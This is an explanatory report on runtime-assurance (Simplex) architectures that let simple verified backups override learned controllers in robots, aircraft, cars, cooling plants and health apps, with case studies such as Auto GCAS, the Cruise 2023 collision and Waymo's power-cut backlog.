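Returning control to the primary controller as soon as the trigger stops firing can make the system switch back and forth. Suppose the robot's backup takes over at a gap of 1.30 m. After one period of braking, the robot is moving at 1.8 m/s with 1.11 m left, just above the 1.09 m threshold for that speed. The primary would regain control and accelerate for a tenth of a second before the backup took over again. This "chatter" doesn't break the guarantee, because the decision module still checks every action, but it can wear out actuators, interrupt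 onboard equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

The usual remedy is to set a stricter condition for returning control to the primary than for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues base both conditions on distance from obstacles for a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the rover must be at least 0.41 m from an obstacle to be recoverable. This includes 0.2 m for braking, a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm for gaps between its sensors. The primary gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps at full speed.

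A time delay can achieve the same. Musau and colleagues ran learned controllers on a one-tenth-scale car, and their decision module returns control to the primary only after it has behaved safely for 25 control periods, or 1.25 seconds. A third method simulates the primary for several steps and returns control to it if the trigger would not fire at any of them. Hobbs and colleagues call a system "latched" if it stays with the backup until a separate release condition holds, such as a human operator's approval.

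Another option is to avoid abrupt switches altogether. Active set invariance filtering, which Hobbs and colleagues describe alongside Simplex, changes the primary's command only as much as safety requires. At each step it solves

minimise ‖u − u_primary‖² subject to u keeping the system in its safe set

where u is the command that the machine receives. For the robot, such a filter would reduce the acceleration gradually on the way to the wall instead of slamming on the brakes at the last moment. In a simulation of a very similar case, it intervened slightly earlier than Simplex but more smoothly. It needs more computation, and finding a suitable safe set can be hard.

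### Retraining the primary while the backup is in control

Returning control to the network makes more sense if it is unlikely to repeat its mistake. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore retrains the network while the backup is in control. The network continues to propose actions, but the machine doesn't carry them out. A separate module simulates one step of each proposal and scores it, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions. Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to update the network. The decision module stays the same, so if retraining makes the network worse, it causes more handovers but not an accident.

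The penalties are important because a network that trains only on safe actions gets no information about which actions are unsafe. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a pole and compared two ways of handling unrecoverable actions. One replaced each such action with the backup controller's action and trained the network on the replacement. The other kept the unrecoverable action as a training example with a penalty. In 1,000 test runs per network, those trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average. Those trained with penalties never proposed one in runs of 500 steps.

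The rover had to reach a target among twelve round obstacles. Its backup braked to a stop, turned to a randomly chosen safe direction and drove on slowly enough to remain recoverable. In 10,000 runs, the backup took over at least once in 456, which allowed about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a backup from 1,000 random starting points:

| Retraining updates | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs out of time |
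|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

These 71,000 retraining updates helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training, presumably because they concentrated on situations where the network had failed. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table gives little information about unfamiliar surroundings. After retraining, the network still needed its backup in 8 of 1,000 runs.

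The second case study simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and a controller cannot take back a dose. The backup can only turn off the pump, so it must take over before the network orders too much. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The backup had to intervene in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. In separate tests, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained network in none. The guarantee covers only low blood sugar. Turning off the pump does not correct high blood sugar and would eventually cause it.

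### Testing the switch on a simulated microgrid

For the robot, one formula describes every recoverable state. The recoverable states of an electrical network are harder to find because many voltages and currents interact. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) uses a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state. h is negative in every unsafe state and cannot go from positive to negative while the backup is in control, so any state with a positive h is recoverable.

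The decision module predicts the value of h after one control period if the primary's action u goes ahead. It hands over to the backup if

ĥ(x, u) − λ(u) ≤ 0

where ĥ is the predicted value and λ is the largest error the prediction can have. It also hands over if any voltage or current is close enough to its operating limit to cross it within one period. Evaluating this formula takes much less computation than working out every state the grid could reach, which matters because the module has only 3.2 milliseconds for each decision.

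The test system was a small local grid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, run on an industrial power-system simulator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of 480 volts. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage in proportion to changes in power. The network performed better in normal conditions. In the fullest configuration, it brought the voltage to its target in 81 milliseconds on average, compared with 116 for the backup.

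Damare and colleagues tested whether the trigger fired too early by replacing the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup took over after 127.4 periods on average, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit at 130.2 periods.

A conference version of the paper, also by Damare and colleagues, reports an attack on the network. The researchers searched 100,000 starting states for small changes that would make the network choose an unsafe action, and found five. All five led to a voltage violation when the network worked alone, but none did with the backup in place. Control returned to the network after 8 to 18 periods, depending on how strict the return condition was. With the least strict condition, the retrained network remained vulnerable to some of the five states. The two stricter conditions kept the backup in control longer, which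 allowed more retraining, and the network then handled all five safely. The researchers tested the network on the same states they had used for retraining, so the result may not extend to other attacks.

The microgrid study also qualifies the conclusion from the pole-balancing experiment. Damare and colleagues found that retraining on the network's own simulated proposals helped about as much as retraining on the backup's actions. In the published description, the unrecoverable action that caused the handover still enters the training data with its penalty. This might explain the difference, since the networks that failed to balance the pole had trained without such examples.

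The guarantee holds for an equation model of the grid, which the researchers checked against the more detailed simulator. Voltages in the two differed by at most 0.21%. The system switched away from the dummy controller when the voltage was still 0.46% below the limit, so this margin was larger than the modeling difference. However, the proof does not allow for noise or model error, which the researchers leave to future work. A real grid might also differ more from the simulator than the simulator did from the equations.

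### Checking a plan instead of verifying the backup

Many good backups are themselves too complicated to verify in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement by checking the backup's plans while the system runs. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The primary proposes a command.
2. The backup writes a plan, a list of commands that starts with the primary's and should end somewhere safe.
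3. The decision module simulates the plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if it repeated the last command forever.
4. If the module accepts the plan, it stores the plan and carries out the first command, which is the primary's. If it rejects the plan or runs out of time, it continues with the plan it stored earlier.

The system is safe even if both controllers are wrong or fail to answer, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. For a car, a safe plan might be to steer to the side of the road and stop. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, but a group of them can fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

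A decision module that rejected every plan would also be safe, but the primary would never control the system. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the primary stays in control the whole time if its commands are always recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. Real components will meet these conditions only some of the time, so the quality of the backup still determines how often the primary is in control.

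In the first case study, simulated robots crossed a circle to reach the opposite side. The researchers limited the computation available to both controllers so that the controllers would sometimes produce unsafe plans. In a run with twelve robots, the decision module rejected ten plans and used stored commands instead. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, above the required minimum of 1.7.

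The second case study simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The primary controller sent each aircraft straight across, which would have caused a collision. The backup controller used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks were designed for two aircraft, and the researchers adapted them to larger groups. Black-Box Simplex required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

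| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft safe but forced long detours. Black-Box Simplex allowed much straighter paths because it overrode the primary controller only when the 1,500-foot separation was at risk. With fifteen aircraft, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout without being programmed to do so.

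The margin of half a foot is possible only because the decision module's model and the simulated aircraft were identical. Real aircraft would need a larger separation or a check that allows for uncertainty. In the researchers' test with seven robots, such a check took about 2 milliseconds. For aircraft, computing time could be a more serious obstacle. The researchers' laptop simulated a single F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. The aircraft would remain safe on their stored plan, but might circle for a long time. Faster code or several processors could shorten the check.

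### Run-time assurance and ASTM F3269

Simplex belongs to a wider group of methods called run-time assurance, which monitor a primary controller during operation and change its commands when necessary for safety. Hobbs and colleagues include systems in which the primary controller is a person. Their main example is Auto GCAS, which takes over an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, rolls it level and pulls up. Because the safety functions are separate from the primary controller, engineers can update a learned controller without verifying those functions again.

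A protection of this kind has to fit into the rest of the machine. The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so, leaving them with no protection. The developers therefore asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from these flights that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a crash.

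The decision module can also fail, for example because of a bad sensor reading. If Auto GCAS's estimate of which way is up were wrong, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that the components are healthy and the readings are plausible. A second monitor to watch the first would itself need checking. Supporters of Simplex prefer to keep the switching logic and the backup simple enough to verify thoroughly.

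ASTM F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, offers a possible route to certification. Commercial aviation requires evidence that certain failures happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is hard to produce for a neural network. In the approach behind the standard, most of the evidence needed is about the monitor, the switching logic and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues report that the first version was based on Simplex and that the second also allows filters. But they see run-time assurance as extra protection for a primary controller that already deserves some confidence. Backups for taxiing aircraft and driving systems with two software stacks, which the next section covers, divide the work in the same way.

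The standard's architecture can include several backups, such as separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Two of them may have to act at once and require opposite manoeuvres. One design responds to the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter a no-fly zone to avoid the ground. A single backup that considers all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more to develop and is harder to verify.

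### When the task is seeing

One objection to all these designs is that some tasks have no simpler version. A short program can stop a robot, but nobody can write one that reliably recognises pedestrians in camera images. If the decision module relies on a learned vision model to locate people, it can approve a dangerous action when that model misses someone. The proof of safety is still correct, but it assumes that the vision model has detected everyone, so it does not cover this case.

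The published designs mostly assume that this problem doesn't arise. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers can access the full state of the system, and note that reconstructing it from partial observations is error-prone. Their guarantee for the rover also requires that no obstacle protrude more than a centimetre into the gaps between the rover's 32 distance sensors. Musau and colleagues assume that the car's surroundings are known in advance. Black-Box Simplex helps when the backup is hard to verify, but its decision module still needs an accurate model of the world to check the plans.

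The objection is weaker when safety depends on something easier to measure than what the primary controller has to recognise. The rover's backup needs only the distance to the nearest object, whether that object is a child or a box. One of the controllers that Musau and colleagues tested is a neural network that steers from camera images, but the safety check uses the car's motion and a map of the track and obstacles instead. The primary controller can therefore use vision as long as the check has another source of information.

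A distance sensor can prevent a collision with a pedestrian if it detects the person far enough away, but it cannot detect whether a traffic light is red. A car could treat every light as red unless an independent source, such as a radio signal from the light itself, confirmed that it was green, but without such a source the car would never cross the junction. For tasks like this, a second vision system may be the only available monitor, and verifying it can be as hard as verifying the first.

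## Backup driving and flying systems

An aircraft taxiing along a painted centre line avoids part of this difficulty. A learned component may steer it by camera, but satellite positioning and motion sensors can also indicate its distance from the line. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft electronics company, built a demonstration of run-time assurance based on this setup in 2020.

### Monitoring a neural network on the taxiway

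The network in the demonstration uses camera images to estimate the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line. A conventional controller can then steer the aircraft. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a similar system, whose network has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

Aviation rules require developers to show that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. As Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, points out, nobody can trace anything in a trained network back to a requirement. His team therefore accepted that the network might contain surprises and tried to stop them from affecting safety. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

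- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity as measured by satellite. Cofer's team preferred this estimate.
- The computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is missing or has the larger error, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. It is the last resort, and it starts from the best estimate of the other two.

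The inertial monitor comes last because its position error grows over time. If its accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², the estimated position is off by half a metre after 10 seconds and by 4.5 metres after 30.

One program selects the monitor with the highest confidence, and another uses that monitor's estimate to issue one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, along with proofs that the programs meet those specifications. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data. This check helps determine when the aircraft may recover from a SLOW or HALT command.

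The SLOW command exists because an aircraft that stops on a runway blocks it. Slowing down gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, and it shortens the stopping distance. Suppose an aircraft rolls at 5 m/s, points 5 degrees away from the line and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop and drifts another 1.09 metres sideways while braking. At half the speed, it needs 3.1 metres and drifts 0.27 metres, so it can safely get closer to the edge before it has to stop.

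To test the monitors, Cofer's team deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, while another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Collins Aerospace, which ran the demonstration on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The published results are videos and pictures of individual runs. They show that the arrangement can work, but don't give the rates of missed deviations or needless stops that a designer would need to judge the trigger.

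Cofer also raised the objection that monitors and a backup may be as hard to verify as the network. This is less of a problem for taxiing, because halting is simple and several instruments can measure position. Another problem is that if GPS is accurate enough to check the network, it is probably accurate enough to steer by. The network is most useful where GPS is poor, but the remaining monitors there are an inertial estimate that drifts and a vision program that may struggle in the same bad light as the network. The team's next project was avoiding other aircraft in flight, where halting is impossible. Its design includes a conventional avoidance function as the backup.

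### What newer taxiing research adds

The Collins monitors bypass the network's estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the estimate but allows for its errors. The paper simulates a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft and divides the robot's situation into 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. Conformal prediction turns the network's single best guess into a set of possible states. The set is just large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, provided that new images resemble the calibration images.

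A program called a shield then permits an action only if its risk is acceptable in every state in the set. If the robot might be at the centre or far to the left, the shield rules out steering left. If the robot might be far to the left or far to the right, the shield may permit no action, leaving the robot "stuck".

Larger sets made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway but more likely to get stuck. With 95% coverage, the robot completed more runs than with a shield that relied on the network's best guess. With 99% or 99.5% coverage, it got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the simpler shield. Scarbro and colleagues suggest that a stuck robot could take another reading, halt or call an operator, but their study doesn't cover that choice. A real vehicle would need a planned response, because the backup has to act when the vehicle gets stuck.

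The mathematical guarantee is also weaker than the word "shield" implies. Let λ be the highest risk of failure that the shield accepts for one action, looking five steps ahead and assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. If the network made no errors and the robot never got stuck, the chance of failure within n steps would be at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

At λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the study, the bound over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, so it rules out very little. Keeping the bound below 1% would require a λ of about 0.0003. The robot can do much better than the bound, but Scarbro and colleagues have not yet proved an overall bound of this kind for a network that makes errors.

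Two other papers examine when such a network fails. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the images for Boeing's taxiing network into bright and dark and models the network's errors separately for each, so an analysis of the whole system can include a change of light during the run. In a simulation in *GUARDIAN* (2026), an attacker's small changes to the observations pushed an aircraft without a safety filter past its limits at only 5 m/s.

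*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) covers a different aviation task, in which a neural network compresses a large body of data. The backup is a lookup table of the inputs the network is known to get wrong. If the full data had a million entries and the network got 2% of them wrong, the table would need 20,000 entries. A less accurate network needs a larger table, but the combined system is no less safe. An exact match with a table entry triggers the backup, so there are no false alarms or missed detections. This works only because the developers can check the network on every input beforehand, which is impossible with camera images of a taxiway.

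Camera-based taxiing has reached real aircraft. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* reports that Boeing began assessing a learned taxiing system with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency in 2023 and has since demonstrated one on a Cessna Caravan. Boeing says the system controls steering, thrust and brakes under a pilot's oversight, so a person is still the last backup.

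### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The best field evidence for a simple override comes from Auto GCAS, the fighter aircraft system whose primary controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his instructor radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

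According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Auto GCAS takes its position from GPS and compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored digital map of the terrain. It needs no camera and does not have to assess the pilot's condition, so its trigger works whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented.

The US Air Force fitted the system to F-16s from 2014 and to F-35s from 2019. NASA credited it with saving nine lives in an early count, and Defence Blog reports a slightly later count by Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, of ten pilots and nine F-16s saved. Both counts are old, so the current total may be higher. Counting a save requires judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but there is little doubt of that when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive.

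These rescues are good evidence that a verified override can work in service for years, but weaker evidence about learned controllers. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The controller it supervises is also a trained person who very rarely flies at the ground. A neural network with a systematic fault could do so every time the same situation arose, and the backup would have to succeed far more often. Pilots can also override Auto GCAS if it acts wrongly, but a system meant to restrain a faulty network can't let the network override it. Researchers have begun to apply newer methods to the same type of aircraft, such as the mathematical safety filter on the VISTA F-16 test jet in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026).

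Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot in flight, but if the pilot cannot continue, the only lasting safe state is on the ground. Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft by itself. AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026) describes its first use in a real emergency, when a twin turboprop's cabin altitude rose above safe levels. The system engaged automatically and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver.

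Thin cabin air is only a proxy for an incapacitated crew. Both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, so the trigger had given a false alarm about their fitness to fly. They could have cancelled the system, but they let it finish because they were in cloud over mountains with ice forming on the aircraft. A false alarm does much less harm when a competent person can cancel it.

### Two driving systems in one car

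NVIDIA developed DRIVE AV with Mercedes-Benz for the new CLA. It runs a learned driving system and a conventional one in the same car. The learned system is "end-to-end", meaning that a model turns sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-written stages in between. NVIDIA states that this model does the core driving, while a parallel "classical safety stack" (a complete set of driving software) adds redundancy and guardrails.

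Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the full system. In his talk at the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang said that the learned stack drives when the evaluator is confident in it, and that the classical stack takes over otherwise. This is the Simplex arrangement, except that the switch depends on the evaluator's confidence instead of a calculation of which states are recoverable.

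NVIDIA documents that the product has both stacks and is classified as level 2 driver assistance, which means that a person must watch the road and remain responsible. NVIDIA also claims that the safety software keeps the car within "defined safety parameters", but its announcement doesn't list the parameters or explain how anyone tested them. The announcement also omits the evaluator, so readers can't examine its threshold or see how often the classical stack drives. Mercedes-Benz chief executive Ola Källenius described more than an hour of uninterrupted driving through heavy traffic, but one trip by an interested party is weak evidence for the safety claim.

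The car has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the independent European crash-test programme. NVIDIA attributes the rating partly to the car's active safety features, such as those that help avoid collisions. The rating does not measure whether the evaluator hands over at the right time. Testing that would require putting the car in situations where the learned stack is known to fail and recording which stack was driving.

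The conventional stack has its own rules, but it may share cameras, maps or a perception model with the learned stack, and then both could miss the same pedestrian. For now, the driver is a third layer of protection, but only if they are still paying attention after a long stretch without problems.

### The stop required of a driverless car

A car with nobody at the wheel cannot rely on a person to take over when the system fails. SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 3, the system may ask a person to take over. At level 4, it drives by itself within stated conditions, such as one city in moderate rain. If the car leaves those conditions or a part fails, the system has to bring the car to a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. SAE calls this state a minimal risk condition.

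The definition allows the car to stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or drive on to a car park. Stopping in the lane relies least on damaged sensors but may leave the car in the way of fast traffic or an ambulance. Pulling over clears the road, but the car must steer and recognise free space, perhaps with the component that has failed.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Cruise was a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, but it ran over her before it stopped. It then began to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour.

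In its recall report to the US road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and that it was programmed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic. The car had therefore detected that something was wrong and carried out a fallback as programmed, but the fallback was meant for a different kind of crash.

Cruise's car needed to stay still after the collision. The computer at the English chemical reactor made the opposite mistake when it froze controls that it should have kept adjusting. A car's picture of its surroundings is also harder to trust after a collision, because it may already have been wrong and a person under the car may be out of view of most sensors.

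The rule for comparing losses suggests how cautious the car should be. Suppose that blocking a lane after a collision does 1 unit of harm and that driving off with a person trapped underneath does 10,000. Pulling over is justified only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 10,000, and a single judgement about the type of impact can hardly establish that. On a motorway, blocking a lane does more harm, so a higher risk may be acceptable.

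California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, the company recalled the software in 950 cars and changed it so that cars would stay stopped after this kind of collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so there is little road experience with the new rule.

### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Before proceeding, a car sometimes also requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre that it has read the junction correctly. Waymo said publicly a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and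 added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service during the outage.

Each request was a reasonable precaution by itself. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller. But all the cars shared one backup, and a single event made many of them need it at once, which staffing for an average day does not protect against.

Such a system can jam quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. A fleet of 1,000 cars has ten remote operators, who each need one minute per answer and can together give 600 answers an hour. On a normal day, each car asks for help once in ten hours, so the operators get 100 requests an hour and cars rarely wait. In a power cut, each car has to ask for help at a junction after every 15 minutes of driving. The operators can still give only 600 answers an hour, so each car gets one every 100 minutes on average.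 It spends 15 of those minutes driving, one being served and 84 waiting, which means that about 840 cars are stopped in the road waiting for an operator at any moment.

Answering every request immediately would take more than 60 operators, even if the requests arrived at even intervals. Reducing the number of requests is easier. If the cars requested help at only one in ten of the same junctions, the operators would receive about 400 requests an hour, well within their capacity.

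Waymo chose this second approach. It announced a fleet-wide update that tells cars about a power cut so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively, and said it would revise its confirmation rules and emergency procedures. Fewer confirmation requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. A car could instead wait somewhere harmless, but it would have to choose the place before it entered the queue, while it could still move without an answer.

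## Rules and simple models as backups in industry, health and online services

Waymo's remote operators could respond to only a few cars at a time. A cooling plant with a learned controller has a more dependable backup in the rules that ran it before. These rules are still installed on site, so they don't depend on a remote centre, and the plant's staff have long experience with them.

### Cooling Google's data centres

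In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a model that recommended cooling settings to data centre operators. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort, so engineers let a new system control the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

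1. The system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and sends it to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break the operators' safety limits. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The local control system in the data centre checks this action against its own limits before carrying it out.

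The local check still works if the cloud software has a bug or a command arrives garbled. But neither check can catch a setting that is within all the limits and still wrong for the conditions, so the system also monitors the results. If the learned controller violates a safety limit, control passes automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time, and the on-site rules then take over.

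The handover is gradual, to give the plant time to adjust. If the learned controller has been supplying water at 50°F and the rules call for 44°F, an immediate switch would require six degrees of extra cooling at once and might start several machines together.

Gamble and Gao report that the energy used per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and around 30% below it nine months later. The engineers had restricted the controller to a narrow range of settings, so a wider range might have saved more. However, the baseline is the plants' own past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the improvement. Gamble and Gao also do not report how often the rules had to take over, which would be the most useful figure for designing backups.

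### Two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues described a later trial in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both sites had a conventional rule-based controller, the Sequence of Operations, which selects the machines to run and sets their target values. The learned controller chose twelve of these settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps.

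It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. Software can guarantee the first kind by never issuing a forbidden command. The second kind requires a prediction, which came from an ensemble of ten neural networks. For an upper limit u on a reading, the controller kept an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the networks' average prediction and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with a predicted temperature of 44.4°F passes if σ is 0.4, but fails if σ is 0.9, because the total is then 45.3°F. The controller applied this test to as many as 100,000 candidate actions before each decision.

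The plant returned to its rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or could not produce any permitted action. The research team and Trane could also switch the controller off by hand, and Trane then had to flip a switch before it could resume control.

Some of these fallbacks were false alarms. The building managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly, and some of the limits contradicted each other. This left the learned controller with no permitted action, so it gave up control although nothing was wrong with the plant. When Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers' decisions, they found that the rule-based controller sometimes took actions that the constraints prohibited for the learned one, and they relaxed those constraints. A backup may not obey the limits that trigger it, so designers should test it against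 those limits.

Faulty sensors can cause errors in both a learned controller and the checks on it. At one point, the thermometer inside a chiller (a machine that cools water) read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The controller learned that setting the chiller to 47°F still produced 45°F water in the pipe, which was the limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same setting would produce 47°F water until the controller adapted. The check on the supply pipe would catch this if the pipe's thermometer was right. If that thermometer was wrong, the controller and the check would share the error.

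To measure the savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each handover, because the previous controller's settings still affected the plant, and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller saved 9% at the campus and 13% at the complex, with similar comfort. These savings are smaller than Google's 30%, but the evidence is better, since both controllers ran in the same weeks and engineers had tuned the rules beforehand. The daily alternation also meant that the backup ran the plant every other day, so a fault in it would soon have been noticed.

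There is little public evidence that such systems have spread since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for commercial cooling on these two experiments, which it distinguishes from a "broad durable rollout". It also does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there. The classification hardly matters for designing a backup, because in either case a learned model chooses the settings and can be wrong.

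### A coin toss in a toothbrushing trial

A new treatment often has no established rules to fall back on. Oralytics is an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush better. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the app with 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles. Twice a day for 70 days, a learning algorithm used data from each patient's electric toothbrush and phone to set the probability of sending a prompt, then used that probability to decide at random whether to send one.

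The trial had three fallbacks:

- If a phone could not get a new schedule of prompts, it used the last one it had received.
- If the algorithm could not make a schedule, for example because data were missing, the software decided each prompt with a probability of 0.5, like a coin toss.
- If data for learning were missing or malformed, the software stored them but left them out of the algorithm's next update.

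The first fallback worked because the system made a schedule for the full 70 days every morning. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that the first day of each schedule used the patient's current data, the rest of the first two weeks used a modified set of data, and all later days used the coin toss. A phone that lost contact would therefore keep prompting the patient, but the prompts would become less personalized over time.

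A coin toss suits this trial well as a backup because researchers can specify it in advance. They must register a clinical trial's treatment before the trial starts, and the algorithm is part of the treatment. If staff improvised whenever the server failed, nobody could say exactly what the trial had tested. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that such improvised decisions often go undocumented and are then hard to reproduce.

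Knowing the probability of each decision also helps researchers estimate whether prompts work. They can weight each outcome by 1/p, where p is the probability of the decision that the patient actually received. With a coin toss, p is 0.5, so every outcome has a weight of 2. A rule that always sent a prompt would produce no data on what happens without one, and an improvised decision has no known p. A coin toss would be an unacceptable way to choose a drug dose. It is acceptable here only because both options are harmless, and an unnecessary reminder to brush is a small nuisance.

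Logging what a backup rule does is as important as the rule itself. Ghosh and colleagues describe a failure in HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates instead. The system did not log these estimates, and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions.

Trella and colleagues published a table of the failures that triggered a fallback in Oralytics. They add up to 109 patient-days, about 2% of the 5,530 in the trial. The stored schedule, the simplest of the three fallbacks to use at the moment of failure, covered 94 of these, during server failures in November and January. The coin toss covered only seven, and the remaining eight affected only the learning.

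Other faults triggered no fallback. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) report in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* that a central program once stopped waiting too early and sent some patients blank schedules. The algorithm was working correctly, so its health checks detected no problem. Staff found the fault when they noticed how few patients had prompts on their phones.

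The same paper covers MiWaves, an app for young adults who want to use less cannabis. If its algorithm failed, the central program was supposed to make the random choice itself. But both ran on one computer and shared its memory, so both crashed when the memory ran out. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables two protections at once. The team added memory and an automatic warning. Ghosh and colleagues recommend running such components in separate containers, each with its own share of memory and processing power.

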